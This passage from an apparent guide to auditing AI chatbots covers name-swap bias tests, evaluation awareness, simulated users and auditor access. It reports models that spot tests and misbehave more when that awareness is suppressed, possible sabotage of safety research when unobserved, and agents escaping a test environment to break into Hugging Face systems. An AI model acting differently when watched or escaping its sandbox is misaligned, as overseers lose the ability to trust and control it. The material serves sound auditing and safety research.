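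*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) found that testing only with software-generated questions can change which system looks best. The paper looked at systems that search a collection of documents before answering. Developers often test these systems with questions generated from the same documents, whereas real users' questions are often short.

### A result that carried over

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that effects can carry over. The study measured how a model's judgment of a sentence changes when the sentence names a different politician, company or news source. A typical artificial sentence describes a policy plan whose funding claims collapsed when partners asked for proof. The right label is "not credible" whether the plan came from Sweden or Algeria, so if changing the country changes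 the label, the model is relying on the name.

To check the results from the artificial sentences, the researchers repeated the test on natural text from news articles, social media posts, financial reporting and fact-checked statements. They replaced the original name with each of the others and calculated a bias score for every name. For two versions of Llama 3, the names that did badly in artificial text mostly did badly in natural text too, with a correlation between the scores of 0.74 to 0.98, depending on the dataset and language.

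A high correlation doesn't mean that the effects were the same size, since the correlation would be perfect even if every effect were half as large in natural text. GPT-5.1 had also rewritten sentences in the natural text to remove confounders such as gender and geography, which made the text less natural. The study covered only models with public weights and only tasks in which the model picks a label.

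This result may have carried over because the model did the same task in both versions and only the sentences changed. Lum and colleagues changed the whole task, and the tests that Guey and colleagues compared also differed in the form of the answer. But keeping the task the same doesn't guarantee that a result will carry over. Karvonen and Marks kept the task of screening résumés and still saw the effect of a name grow several times larger.

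### When a test looks like a test

Artificial inputs cause a further problem with AI, because a model may recognize them as a test and behave differently. Researchers call this ability to recognize tests evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether records of AI conversations and coding sessions came from tests or real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. A score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The newest model in each company's family scored highest within that family.

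These models were answering a direct question about testing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that their answers don't show whether a model recognized the test while answering the original prompt.

An auditor's writing style can reveal a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models were 13% to 27% more likely to suspect a test when the text sounded like an AI researcher's. Telling the models they were talking to real users reduced their suspicion only a little, and they still put the probability of a test at 15% to 55%. Auditors should therefore be wary of tidy templates, and of assuming that adding a sentence to the prompt will make one convincing.

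### Measuring realism

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has published a detailed example of how to measure a test's realism. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research if they worked as research assistants inside an AI company. They used Petri, a tool in which one language model tests another by playing the user and faking the results of the tested model's actions. To make the simulations more convincing, they built a version that imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

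They measured realism in three ways:

- **Pairwise comparison.** A model reads two records and picks the one more likely to be a test. If it can't tell them apart, it will be right about half the time.
- **Questions afterwards.** The researchers load one record into a model's context, as if the model had just taken part in it, and ask whether it was a test.
- **Unprompted mentions.** Another model searches the tested model's answers and reasoning for signs that it suspected a test, and people check what it flags.

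A model might identify a test because the task is unusual or because the simulated surroundings are unconvincing. To separate these causes, the researchers summarized tasks from records of their own staff using Claude Code, then ran the same tasks in the simulation. Any difference between the real and simulated records then came from the surroundings. Most models did no better than chance at spotting the simulation, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

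The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognize as tests, and the models often said the situations were unusually sensitive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 26.5% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 36.3% with it. For the pre-release Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was.

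Souly and colleagues argue that when a task makes a model suspect it is being tested, the result may be less distorted than it seems. If real tasks of the same kind also look like tests, the model will be just as suspicious in real use, and the simulation will still predict its behavior. This holds only if the tested tasks are as common in real use as in the test, and the researchers say models probably don't yet do many of these high-stakes tasks.

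The tests found no confirmed sabotage. But a model that sabotaged research only when it assigned almost no chance to being caught could have passed. The result is therefore weaker evidence about real use than the same result from a test the models couldn't recognize.

### Does recognizing a test change the answer?

*Value Leakage* (2026) provides the evidence closest to a name-swap audit. When the researchers added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation, the models' measured bias fell greatly. The paper argues that hidden suspicion of a test is unlikely to have driven the original results, because a model that already suspected one would not have reacted to the note. That is reasonable, but a model that was only partly suspicious could also have reacted.

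Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, raised or lowered the internal signal for test awareness in open models. When they lowered it in Qwen3, the share of harmful tasks the model carried out rose from 20% to 42%, so an ordinary test would have made this model look safer than it was. In another model, QwQ, lowering the signal reduced the share from 36% to 29%, while raising the signal increased the share to 56%. QwQ sometimes complied with a harmful request because it treated the exercise as hypothetical.

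Anthropic did a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI. A study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, described by Bharadwaj on the Alignment Forum, found that open models that mention being tested get inflated safety scores.

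By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted thoughts about being tested into the reasoning of open models and found little effect on the models' benchmark results. These findings needn't conflict, because they concern different models and behavior. Whether a model mentions a test doesn't establish whether it acts on that thought.

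*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

An outside auditor can't adjust a service's internal signals but can vary how test-like the prompts look. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) proposes a measure called the safety validity gap:

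gap = | score on test-like prompts − score on matched prompts that look like real use |

If a chatbot refuses 90% of dangerous requests written like exam questions and 70% of the same requests written like ordinary messages, the gap is 20 points, and the exam format makes the chatbot look safer. The paper also uses harmless prompts as a control, where the gap should be close to zero. Because the gap is an absolute value, an auditor should also report which score was higher.

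### Best case or worst case?

People often defend or attack an artificial test by claiming to know whether it understates or overstates failures in real use. Ramaswamy and colleagues presented their test of ChatGPT Health as close to a best case. Companies tend to argue that such tests are a worst case because contrived prompts provoke failures that ordinary users never see. Each argument is right about some tests.

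*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated auditing, provides an example in the companies' favor. It used Petri to test whether coding assistants would cheat when a task was impossible. When the auditing model had a real codebase to draw on, the average cheating score, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing of auditor and tested model and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. Model judges also rated the scenarios in both pairings as more realistic.

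Realism may not be the only cause of the fall, since the codebase could have limited the auditing model's freedom to invent situations that tempt the tested model to cheat. Other materials raised the score. In one pairing, it rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditing model could read records of the tested model's answers on a related benchmark. Giving the auditing model only the benchmark's abstract produced much of this increase.

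| Change | What happened | How the artificial test erred |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks added a company's details to hiring prompts | Racial gaps grew from under 2 points to as much as 11 | Too favorable |
| Slater and colleagues gave the auditing model a real codebase | Cheating scores fell in two pairings and stayed low in the other two | Too harsh, if realism caused the fall |
| *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* replaced synthetic images with real ones | All four systems scored higher | Too harsh |
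| Guey and colleagues compared forced choices with free writing | The bias changed direction | Neither, because the two tests measured different things |

The chat products and APIs compared earlier also differed in both directions. A single test can err both ways, because a test set with many emergencies raises the average failure rate, while tidy wording may lower the rate for each emergency. Nobody can tell from the design alone which error is larger.

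The auditor has to measure whether a controlled test overstates or understates the failure rate in real use. One way is to choose some of the test cases at random, rewrite each one more naturally, and run both versions on the same service in the same week. If the original versions fail 30% of the time and the natural ones 20%, the original test overstated the failure rate by about 10 percentage points on those cases, with a margin of error that depends on how many there were. If the auditor changes the wording first and the answer format afterwards, the results will also show which change mattered.

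The auditor then has to repeat the comparison for every service. Reducing test awareness made Qwen3 more willing to carry out harmful tasks and QwQ less willing, so a correction measured on one of these models would have adjusted the other's results in the wrong direction.

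## Putting real users and real conversations into the experiment

An auditor who rewrites a test case in more natural words is still guessing how people write. Auditors can avoid guessing by editing real conversations, recruiting people to use the chatbot, or sending prompts through people's own accounts. All three methods still allow a controlled comparison. Having a language model play the user is cheaper, but simulated users differ from real ones in ways that can spoil the comparison.

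### Editing conversations people really had

An auditor can take a logged message, change one element and send both versions to the service many times. The rest of the message stays as the user wrote it, including details an auditor wouldn't think to invent.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this for thousands of messages, most of them from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Their system works in four steps:

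1. It sends a real message to the model under test and collects 30 answers.
2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behavior in the answers and writes a yes-or-no question that defines it. The question then stays fixed.
3. The second model edits the message in 10 to 15 ways to test possible causes, and collects 30 new answers each time.
4. A judge model scores how well the results support the proposed explanation.

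In one case, a user had asked for an explanation of animation code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, Google's Gemma-3-27B wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the system renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the misleading names had caused it. An auditor inventing coding questions would probably have chosen sensible names and missed the problem.

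Each investigation cost about $1.90, not counting the answers from the model under test. An auditor of a commercial service would also have to pay for those answers, and 10 to 15 edits require 330 to 480 of them. The team tested models that anyone can download, but the method needs only inputs and outputs, so an outsider could use it on any service with an API.

Changing only one thing is harder in a real message than in an invented one, because real messages are often long and a change in one place can require changes elsewhere. Karvonen and colleagues had a model flag edits that changed more than one thing, and had another model redo each edit from a short description to see whether the effect appeared again. Each check removed about a tenth of the results.

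This design can't estimate how often people encounter a failure. The system investigated only behavior that seemed unexpected and appeared in at least 30% of the answers to a message, so it would miss a dangerous answer that appears once in a hundred tries. WildChat is also an imperfect sample of ordinary use because it contains large groups of nearly identical messages from automated programs. The team kept at most five messages from each group.

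An edit works best in the last message of a conversation, because the recorded replies to an earlier one may no longer fit.

### Name swaps in real chats

A company can run the same kind of experiment on a random sample of its own traffic. For their study of names, Eloundou and colleagues sorted about 11.4 million messages from ChatGPT's paying users into 66 common tasks. Only about 30% fit any of them, which suggests that an outsider's list of typical uses might leave out a lot. The team also set aside a random sample of 100,000 messages so it could report results for individual tasks and for traffic as a whole.

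Their way of separating bias from chance would work for any auditor. Suppose ChatGPT suggests teaching projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the user's name. If the auditor compares one answer to a woman with one to a man, a quarter of the pairs will give her teaching and him engineering, which looks like a stereotype. Another quarter will do the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore calculated

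net rate = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

In this example the net rate is 25% − 25% = 0, as it should be.

The researchers had GPT-4o rate the pairs of answers. When they told it which group had received each answer, it called nearly every difference harmful, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. They fixed this by hiding the groups and asking GPT-4o which answer fit which stereotype. Its ratings then had a correlation of 0.86 with people's ratings for gender, but only 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and white names, so the gender results deserve more trust than those comparisons.

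An outsider can copy much of this by using the first messages in public collections such as WildChat. The researchers also published the text that ChatGPT used to pass a user's custom instructions to the model, so an auditor can imitate a stored name through the API. However, stereotype rates across tasks were about 2.15 times as high when the name was in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in the custom instructions, although the two methods mostly agreed on which tasks were worst. An outside copy based on custom instructions could therefore have identified most of the worst tasks but underestimated the bias by about half.

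Users can also give researchers their own records. The GDPR, the European data protection law, gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 80 ChatGPT users obtained their chat histories this way and donated them. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries, and for 96% of them the researchers found no sign that the user had asked ChatGPT to remember anything. ChatGPT had stored health information about 35% of the participants.

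Dash and colleagues didn't run a name-swap experiment on the memories they studied, but an auditor could place a donor's real memories before a question in the prompt, change one entry, and compare the answers. The donors were frequent users recruited through a website for paid research participants, and nearly three-quarters were men. Their histories are also so personal that the auditor might not be able to publish the prompts for others to check.

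### Giving real people a chatbot

Editing a message shows how the chatbot's next answer changes, but not what a person does with that answer. To find out, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups could each consult one chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

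Each participant imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten written cases. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

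They also gave the models the full text of the cases and asked the same questions directly.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care when given the full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

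Participants using a chatbot did much worse than the chatbot alone. In each of the three chatbot groups, fewer than 34.5% of responses named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the right level of care. The control group did about as well as the chatbot groups on the level of care and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

The table shows that some of the loss happened before the model gave its advice. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The rest of the loss came afterwards, when participants failed to pick out a correct suggestion. The models could also be inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other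 to lie down in a dark room.

The gap in naming conditions may be somewhat exaggerated. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one correct condition, so a model that lists several has more chances than a participant, who listed 1.33 on average. The results for the level of care don't have this problem, because everyone chose one option. The gap in those results was smaller, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

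The researchers collected these data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now long out of date. A current model's questions might be better, or its medical knowledge might have improved while it still fails to get the necessary facts from the user. We can't tell which from this study, but anyone can repeat its design. The researchers didn't need the companies' help because participants used the researchers' own chat page, which connected to the models through APIs. This also means the study didn't test ChatGPT as ordinary users see it.

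Paying the 1,298 participants £2.25 each cost about £2,900. The study also needed seven doctors, three pilot studies and 98 replacement participants after technical failures. Most studies of this kind are much smaller. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about 16 studies of how AI affects people's performance. Nearly all the studies were randomized, and the median study had 110 participants. A study with 110 people in two equal groups and a success rate near 50% has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 27 percentage points. With 600 independent responses per group, a study has the same chance of detecting a difference of about 8 points. However, reusing the same ten cases makes such a study less precise as a guide to other illnesses.

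The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed also warned that a company may update the model during the study, and that a control group without AI is becoming harder to find. Reporting what the control group used at least helps readers interpret the results.

The conversations from Bean and colleagues' study are public, so an auditor with little money could take the participants' opening messages, add or remove a mention of a friend's reassurance, and send both versions to a current chatbot. The participants were imagining that they were ill, but they chose their own words and left out details that real patients might also omit.

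### Sending prompts through people's own accounts

Memory and past chats can change a chatbot's answer to the same question. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts and copy back the answers. The researchers compared these with answers from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash through the API.

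Nine of the prompts asked for five recommendations each, such as companies, films or restaurants. The API recommended Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in people's accounts. On one medical exam question, people's accounts gave all four possible answers, including some that the API never gave. The team had chosen exam questions on which the API was already inconsistent, so these results don't show how much answers vary on a typical question.

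Memory may not explain the whole difference, because the comparison also switched from the API to the chat product, and that switch can alter answers even with memory off. Including new accounts in the chat products would have helped separate these causes, but the researchers did not do so.

A further test on the API gives better evidence for the effect of a user's history. The team gave the models 514 exam questions while imitating ten users, either by adding old WildChat conversations or by describing the user. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer with old conversations added that it never gave in ten runs without them. Gemini scored lower for every imitated user than in any ordinary run. Every run used the API, so the added text is the likely cause of these differences.

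An outsider needs only the users' consent to use real accounts, but can't ask those users to do much. Participants in the pilot tests dropped out of longer surveys, so the team limited itself to 13 prompts. It paid $12 an hour, so half an hour from 800 people would cost $4,800 before recruitment fees.

A stronger version would have each person send both messages in a matched pair, in random order and in separate chats. The person's history would then be nearly the same for both. ChatGPT might store something from the first chat, so participants should delete any new memory before sending the second message.

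This works well when the name belongs to someone else, such as a job applicant whose résumé the user wants checked, but poorly when the name is the user's own. If ChatGPT remembers that the user is Emily, a message that begins "I'm Lakisha" contradicts that memory instead of simply changing the name. Comparing the accounts of real Emilys and real Lakishas would avoid the contradiction but bring back every other difference between the two groups.

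### Letting a model play the user

An auditor who wants thousands of long conversations will probably have to simulate the users. If the auditor writes every message in advance, the later ones might not fit the chatbot's replies, so most auditors have a language model play the user. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, had one play a trusting, delusion-prone user.

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, show how many conditions an auditor can test with conversations built from real posts. They turned 40 popular Reddit posts into opening questions and paired each question with 15 styles of user response, such as arguing or venting. They ran every pairing on five models, with and without an instruction to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 conversations.

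Without that instruction, 7,654 of the 7,657 replies analyzed contained at least one persuasion technique, compared with 63.4% of human replies on Reddit. The figure is less alarming than it sounds because the most common technique was an appeal to logic, so a chatbot that gave a reason for its advice could count as persuading. The comparison between topics is more informative. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. The user's style made little difference to the mix of techniques.

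The opening questions came from real life, but a model wrote the user's later messages. If real people would have reacted differently, the later parts of the conversations may not resemble actual use.

Bean and colleagues tested this by replacing their participants with GPT-4o in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. They were also too uniform, because in 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. The simulation did not show which cases people would find difficult. When the simulated score for choosing the level of care was 10 points higher, the real score tended to be only 2 to 3 points higher, and simulated and real scores for naming conditions were unrelated.

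*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 customer service tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all their details at once and seldom complained when the chatbot made a mistake. On an index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Four models that other researchers had built to imitate people scored 46.9 to 67.2.

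A simulator can produce fairly realistic success rates even if it doesn't write like a person. GPT-4o was among the least human in style, yet its success rates differed from people's by an average of 9.6 percentage points across levels of difficulty, compared with 8.1 points between groups of people. An auditor who only wants to know whether customers get their refunds may not need a simulator that writes like a real customer.

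In a controlled comparison, a simulator's reactions matter more than its general manner. An excess of 10 points in how often simulated users complain cancels out if it is the same in both conditions, but the measured difference will be wrong if they fail to react to something that would annoy a real person. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, looked at what users wrote after ChatGPT had clearly challenged or endorsed their opinion, and asked several models to write the user's next message instead.

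| Who wrote the next message | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 points |

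GPT-6 Luna pushed back equally often in both situations. It reacted mainly to whether ChatGPT was right, and sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. One real user had argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and repeated the argument after ChatGPT agreed. When Luna played this user, it explained why the argument was wrong. In a test of whether a chatbot gives in when users disagree with it, Luna would therefore object mainly when the chatbot was wrong and should change its answer anyway.

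The Claude results come from only about 200 conversations, so the ranking of the simulators is uncertain. A language model was also used to classify what counted as pushing back. Huang tried two other models for this, and with one of them there was almost no gap between Luna and real users. The results still give auditors good reason to test a simulator's reactions before relying on it. Showing Luna examples of real replies brought its overall rate of pushing back closer to that of real users, but didn't make it respond to whether ChatGPT agreed or disagreed.

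In audits of discrimination, simulated users may also behave like stereotypes of the people they represent. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared simulated survey answers with real ones. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers. The study covered surveys rather than conversations, but the same exaggeration could easily affect what a simulated user writes to a chatbot. If simulated Black and white users then get different advice, the difference may come from the simulator's stereotypes.

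Simulators may also represent some groups worse than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that the simulated shoppers were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English. Switching the model that played the shopper also changed the tested system's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. An auditor should therefore use at least two simulators and compare a sample of their conversations with those of real people from each group.

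### Comparing the designs

Simulated users are most useful for finding possible failures cheaply. The auditor can then check the failures that seem most serious with real messages or real people.

| Design | Control | Realism | Cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing public or donated conversations | High, if the edit changes only one thing | Real wording, but only the next answer is tested, and the users may be unusual | About $2 per automated investigation, plus the service's answers; donated chats also require recruitment and privacy protection | API or chat product, and consent for donated chats |
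| Editing a random sample of a company's logs | High, as above | Real wording, in the proportions in which people make each kind of request | Staff time, many model answers and privacy protection | The company's private logs |
| Randomly assigning people to chatbots | The auditor controls which chatbot people use, but not what they write | Real wording, follow-up questions and decisions, though often about imagined problems | A few pounds per person for hundreds of people, plus experts' time | API or chat product |
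| Sending prompts through real accounts | High if each person sends both versions; lower when comparing different people | The real product with real memories, but the auditor's prompts | About $12 per person per hour, for a dozen or so prompts each | Users' consent and their help |
| Simulating users | High over the user's role, lower over each message | Uncertain until the auditor compares the simulator with real users | Low enough for thousands of conversations | API, or someone to copy messages into the chat product |

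## What querying alone cannot show, and when to ask for more access

An outsider with black-box access can carry out most of the designs just compared, sometimes with the help of willing users. Researchers and working auditors disagree about how much such audits miss, partly because they use the word "audit" for different jobs.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare black-box access with three other kinds:

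- *Grey-box access* shows some of a model's inner workings, such as the probability it gave each possible next word.
- *White-box access* covers the whole model, including its weights and its activations, which are the numbers it calculates while processing an input. The auditor can also train it further.
- *Outside-the-box access* covers information about how a company built and runs a system, such as its training data, documentation and internal test results.

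They give five reasons why black-box access falls short. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, answered all five in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe.

One reason is that a system can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues say this makes black-box tests unreliable at finding unusual failures. O'Neil replied that her audits involve no such guessing, because she uses all the historical data she can get from companies or regulators to see how a system treated actual people. That is a good answer for her own audits, but outsiders can't get those records by sending queries. Casper and colleagues would probably count them as outside-the-box information.

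Black-box access also prevents auditors from studying the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a question, the auditor can't tell whether the model or a filter was responsible. O'Neil accepts this but doesn't consider it a flaw. In her view, an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and finding the faulty part is a job for whoever fixes it.

Casper and colleagues add that black-box results do little to help developers fix problems. A company that receives a list of failed prompts may train the model on those prompts without fixing the underlying problem. O'Neil thinks auditors who also made repairs would have a conflict of interest, because they would have a reason to find problems they could fix.

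Controlled experiments can trace some errors to a cause without inside access. Koenecke and colleagues traced speech recognition errors to the acoustic models by comparing identical phrases, and Harvey and colleagues traced some of Rufus's mistakes to a missing verb. But only Amazon could find out why the missing verb caused those mistakes.

A fourth objection is that black-box results can mislead because they depend on the inputs the auditor chose. A system might pass a simple discrimination test even though its reasoning is biased. O'Neil says she doesn't care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes, preferably on several different tests. But it is hard to know how many tests are enough. In the hiring study by Karvonen and Marks, models that looked nearly unbiased on simple prompts showed large racial gaps when the prompts described a real employer.

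The last objection concerns explanations. Casper and colleagues say that methods that explain a decision by changing the inputs often misidentify its causes, and that language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning. O'Neil agrees, calling explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense", and would rather test whether the algorithm harms people.

Matched pairs also work by changing inputs, but they support a narrower claim, that the name changed the advice, regardless of how the model processed it. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) compares most black-box evaluation to asking a machine whether it is safe. This criticism is fair for some tests, but not for name-swap tests, which compare the chatbot's advice across names rather than asking it whether it is biased.

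*SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an AI auditing bill, gave California legislators a similar warning. It says that if outsiders see only the outputs of an algorithm that assesses college applicants, separating the influence of essays, grades and extracurricular activities is "nearly impossible". That may be true if they see only real applicants' results, but an auditor who can submit invented applications can vary all three in a factorial design and measure the effect of each.

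### What the inside of a model can add

Casper and colleagues' best argument is that no finite number of queries can guarantee that a system never fails in a certain way, unless the auditor makes further assumptions. Looking inside the model might provide better evidence. Their example is a chatbot that may flatter users according to their politics. If nobody could tell from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model would be unlikely to adjust its answers to the user's politics.

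Searching a chatbot's activations for a name would rarely rule out that the chatbot reacts to names. A chatbot that can greet Lakisha by name must represent the name somewhere, so the auditor would find it. That wouldn't show that the chatbot used the name to set her salary. To test that, the auditor would still have to change the name and compare the answers, or alter the activations and see whether the answer changed.

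Companies resist giving this access because auditors might leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest several safeguards, including confidentiality agreements and secure rooms at the company's offices, and point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. In another arrangement, the auditor develops a test on a mock model and mock data, then submits it to run on the real ones. The same approach might work for usage logs. An auditor could write a program that counts dangerous medical answers, and the company could run it without showing the auditor anyone's conversations. The auditor would then need a way to check that the company had run the program on a fair sample.

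### Why querying is still the minimum

Cen and Alur call black-box access the minimum because it produces direct evidence of how a system behaves. If a chatbot suggests a lower salary for Lakisha, auditors have observed that behavior themselves. A shortage of women called Lakisha in the training data would only be a reason to suspect that the system treats her worse. To get this direct evidence, auditors need to query the product that people use, not just the API.

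An auditor can use the same black-box test on different systems, keep using it after a company changes its training methods, and try situations that haven't yet arisen. But the answers can't establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and they may not be enough to take a company to court.

Deeper access doesn't always include the ability to query the model. In August 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). They could address only seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They couldn't query the main model involved in the break-in, so in that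 respect they had less access than a ChatGPT customer has to ChatGPT.

### An experiment on access

Goyal and colleagues also ran an experiment to find out when access matters. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job, and varied three resources:

- **Access.** The probe saw only the model's output at first, then also its raw scores or word probabilities, and then more and more of its internal layers.
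- **Queries.** The probe had anywhere from a handful of the model's answers to thousands.
- **Computing power.** The researchers measured this by the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

They ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

| Task | Models under audit | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Queries and computing power |
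| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Access |
| Detect lies | 4 open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one internal layer |

The fairness gap was the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a medium-sized or large probe, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The likely reason is that the gap is calculated from outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

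Goyal and colleagues didn't test the effect of a name, but the same reasoning should apply because that effect is also an average difference between outputs. Computing power probably mattered in their work because they used a neural network to make the estimate. An auditor who subtracts one average from another needs almost no computing power.

For the second task, the developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input. A probe score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the final yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or how many queries they had, because the false answers were plausible. Seeing the raw score added 0.08 on average, seeing the last internal layer added another 0.06, and seeing the layer closest to the input added another 0.05. Detection therefore required access to more than the final prediction,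 but even full access gave an average score of only about 0.7.

In the lie-detection task, language models answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A probe with access to one internal layer scored 0.92 on average after training on 100 answers, while a probe without access to any internal layers scored 0.90 after training on 3,000. The extra data nearly made up for the missing access. The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that weren't in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

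These results are weak evidence about commercial services. The classifiers in the first two tasks had five numerical inputs and learned from artificial data, whereas a chatbot receives free text and may answer the same message differently each time. The researchers also trained their probes on more than a thousand similar models for which they knew the right answers, and nobody has a thousand versions of ChatGPT with known biases. Their charts show the best of the 64 runs, but a real auditor wouldn't know which run was best. However, a better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources.

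Goyal and colleagues hope auditors and companies can use such results to negotiate, for example by trading access to a model's internals for more queries. The experiment supports the general idea, but doesn't establish how many queries a given kind of access is worth. It also can't settle the dispute between Casper and O'Neil, because all three tasks had known right answers, and much of their dispute is about failures nobody has thought to look for.

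### When the company recognizes the auditor

The manipulation task illustrates a risk in every outside audit. A model may recognize a test and change its behavior, and the company may also recognize the auditor and give them different answers than ordinary users get.

If a company can recognize auditors and give them safer answers than other users get, good audit results are weaker evidence than bad ones. Dangerous medical advice given to an auditor is still a real failure, and the company had no obvious reason to make itself look worse. But if the auditor receives only safe advice, the result may show only how the service treats auditors. Special treatment would make the measured failure rate too low for the tested prompts, and a ranking of companies could favor the least honest one. Matched pairs don't solve the problem, because the company could treat both versions of a message specially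 and hide a difference that real users experience.

The experiment did not compare the answers to its probes with answers given to ordinary users, but an outside auditor can make that comparison. Volunteers can send a random selection of the auditor's prompts through their own accounts. If their answers resemble the auditor's, the company is less likely to have given the auditor special treatment, at least for those prompts. Memory and other account settings could also cause differences, so a mismatch wouldn't prove that the company had cheated.

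Keeping the prompts secret during the audit also helps. The auditor can still register the plan in advance by using a registry that keeps plans private until a chosen date. Goyal and colleagues simulated the manipulation and present no evidence that a commercial service treats auditors this way. Even so, an auditor who reports finding no problems should say whether the company could have known about the test.

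### Rules, bans and budgets

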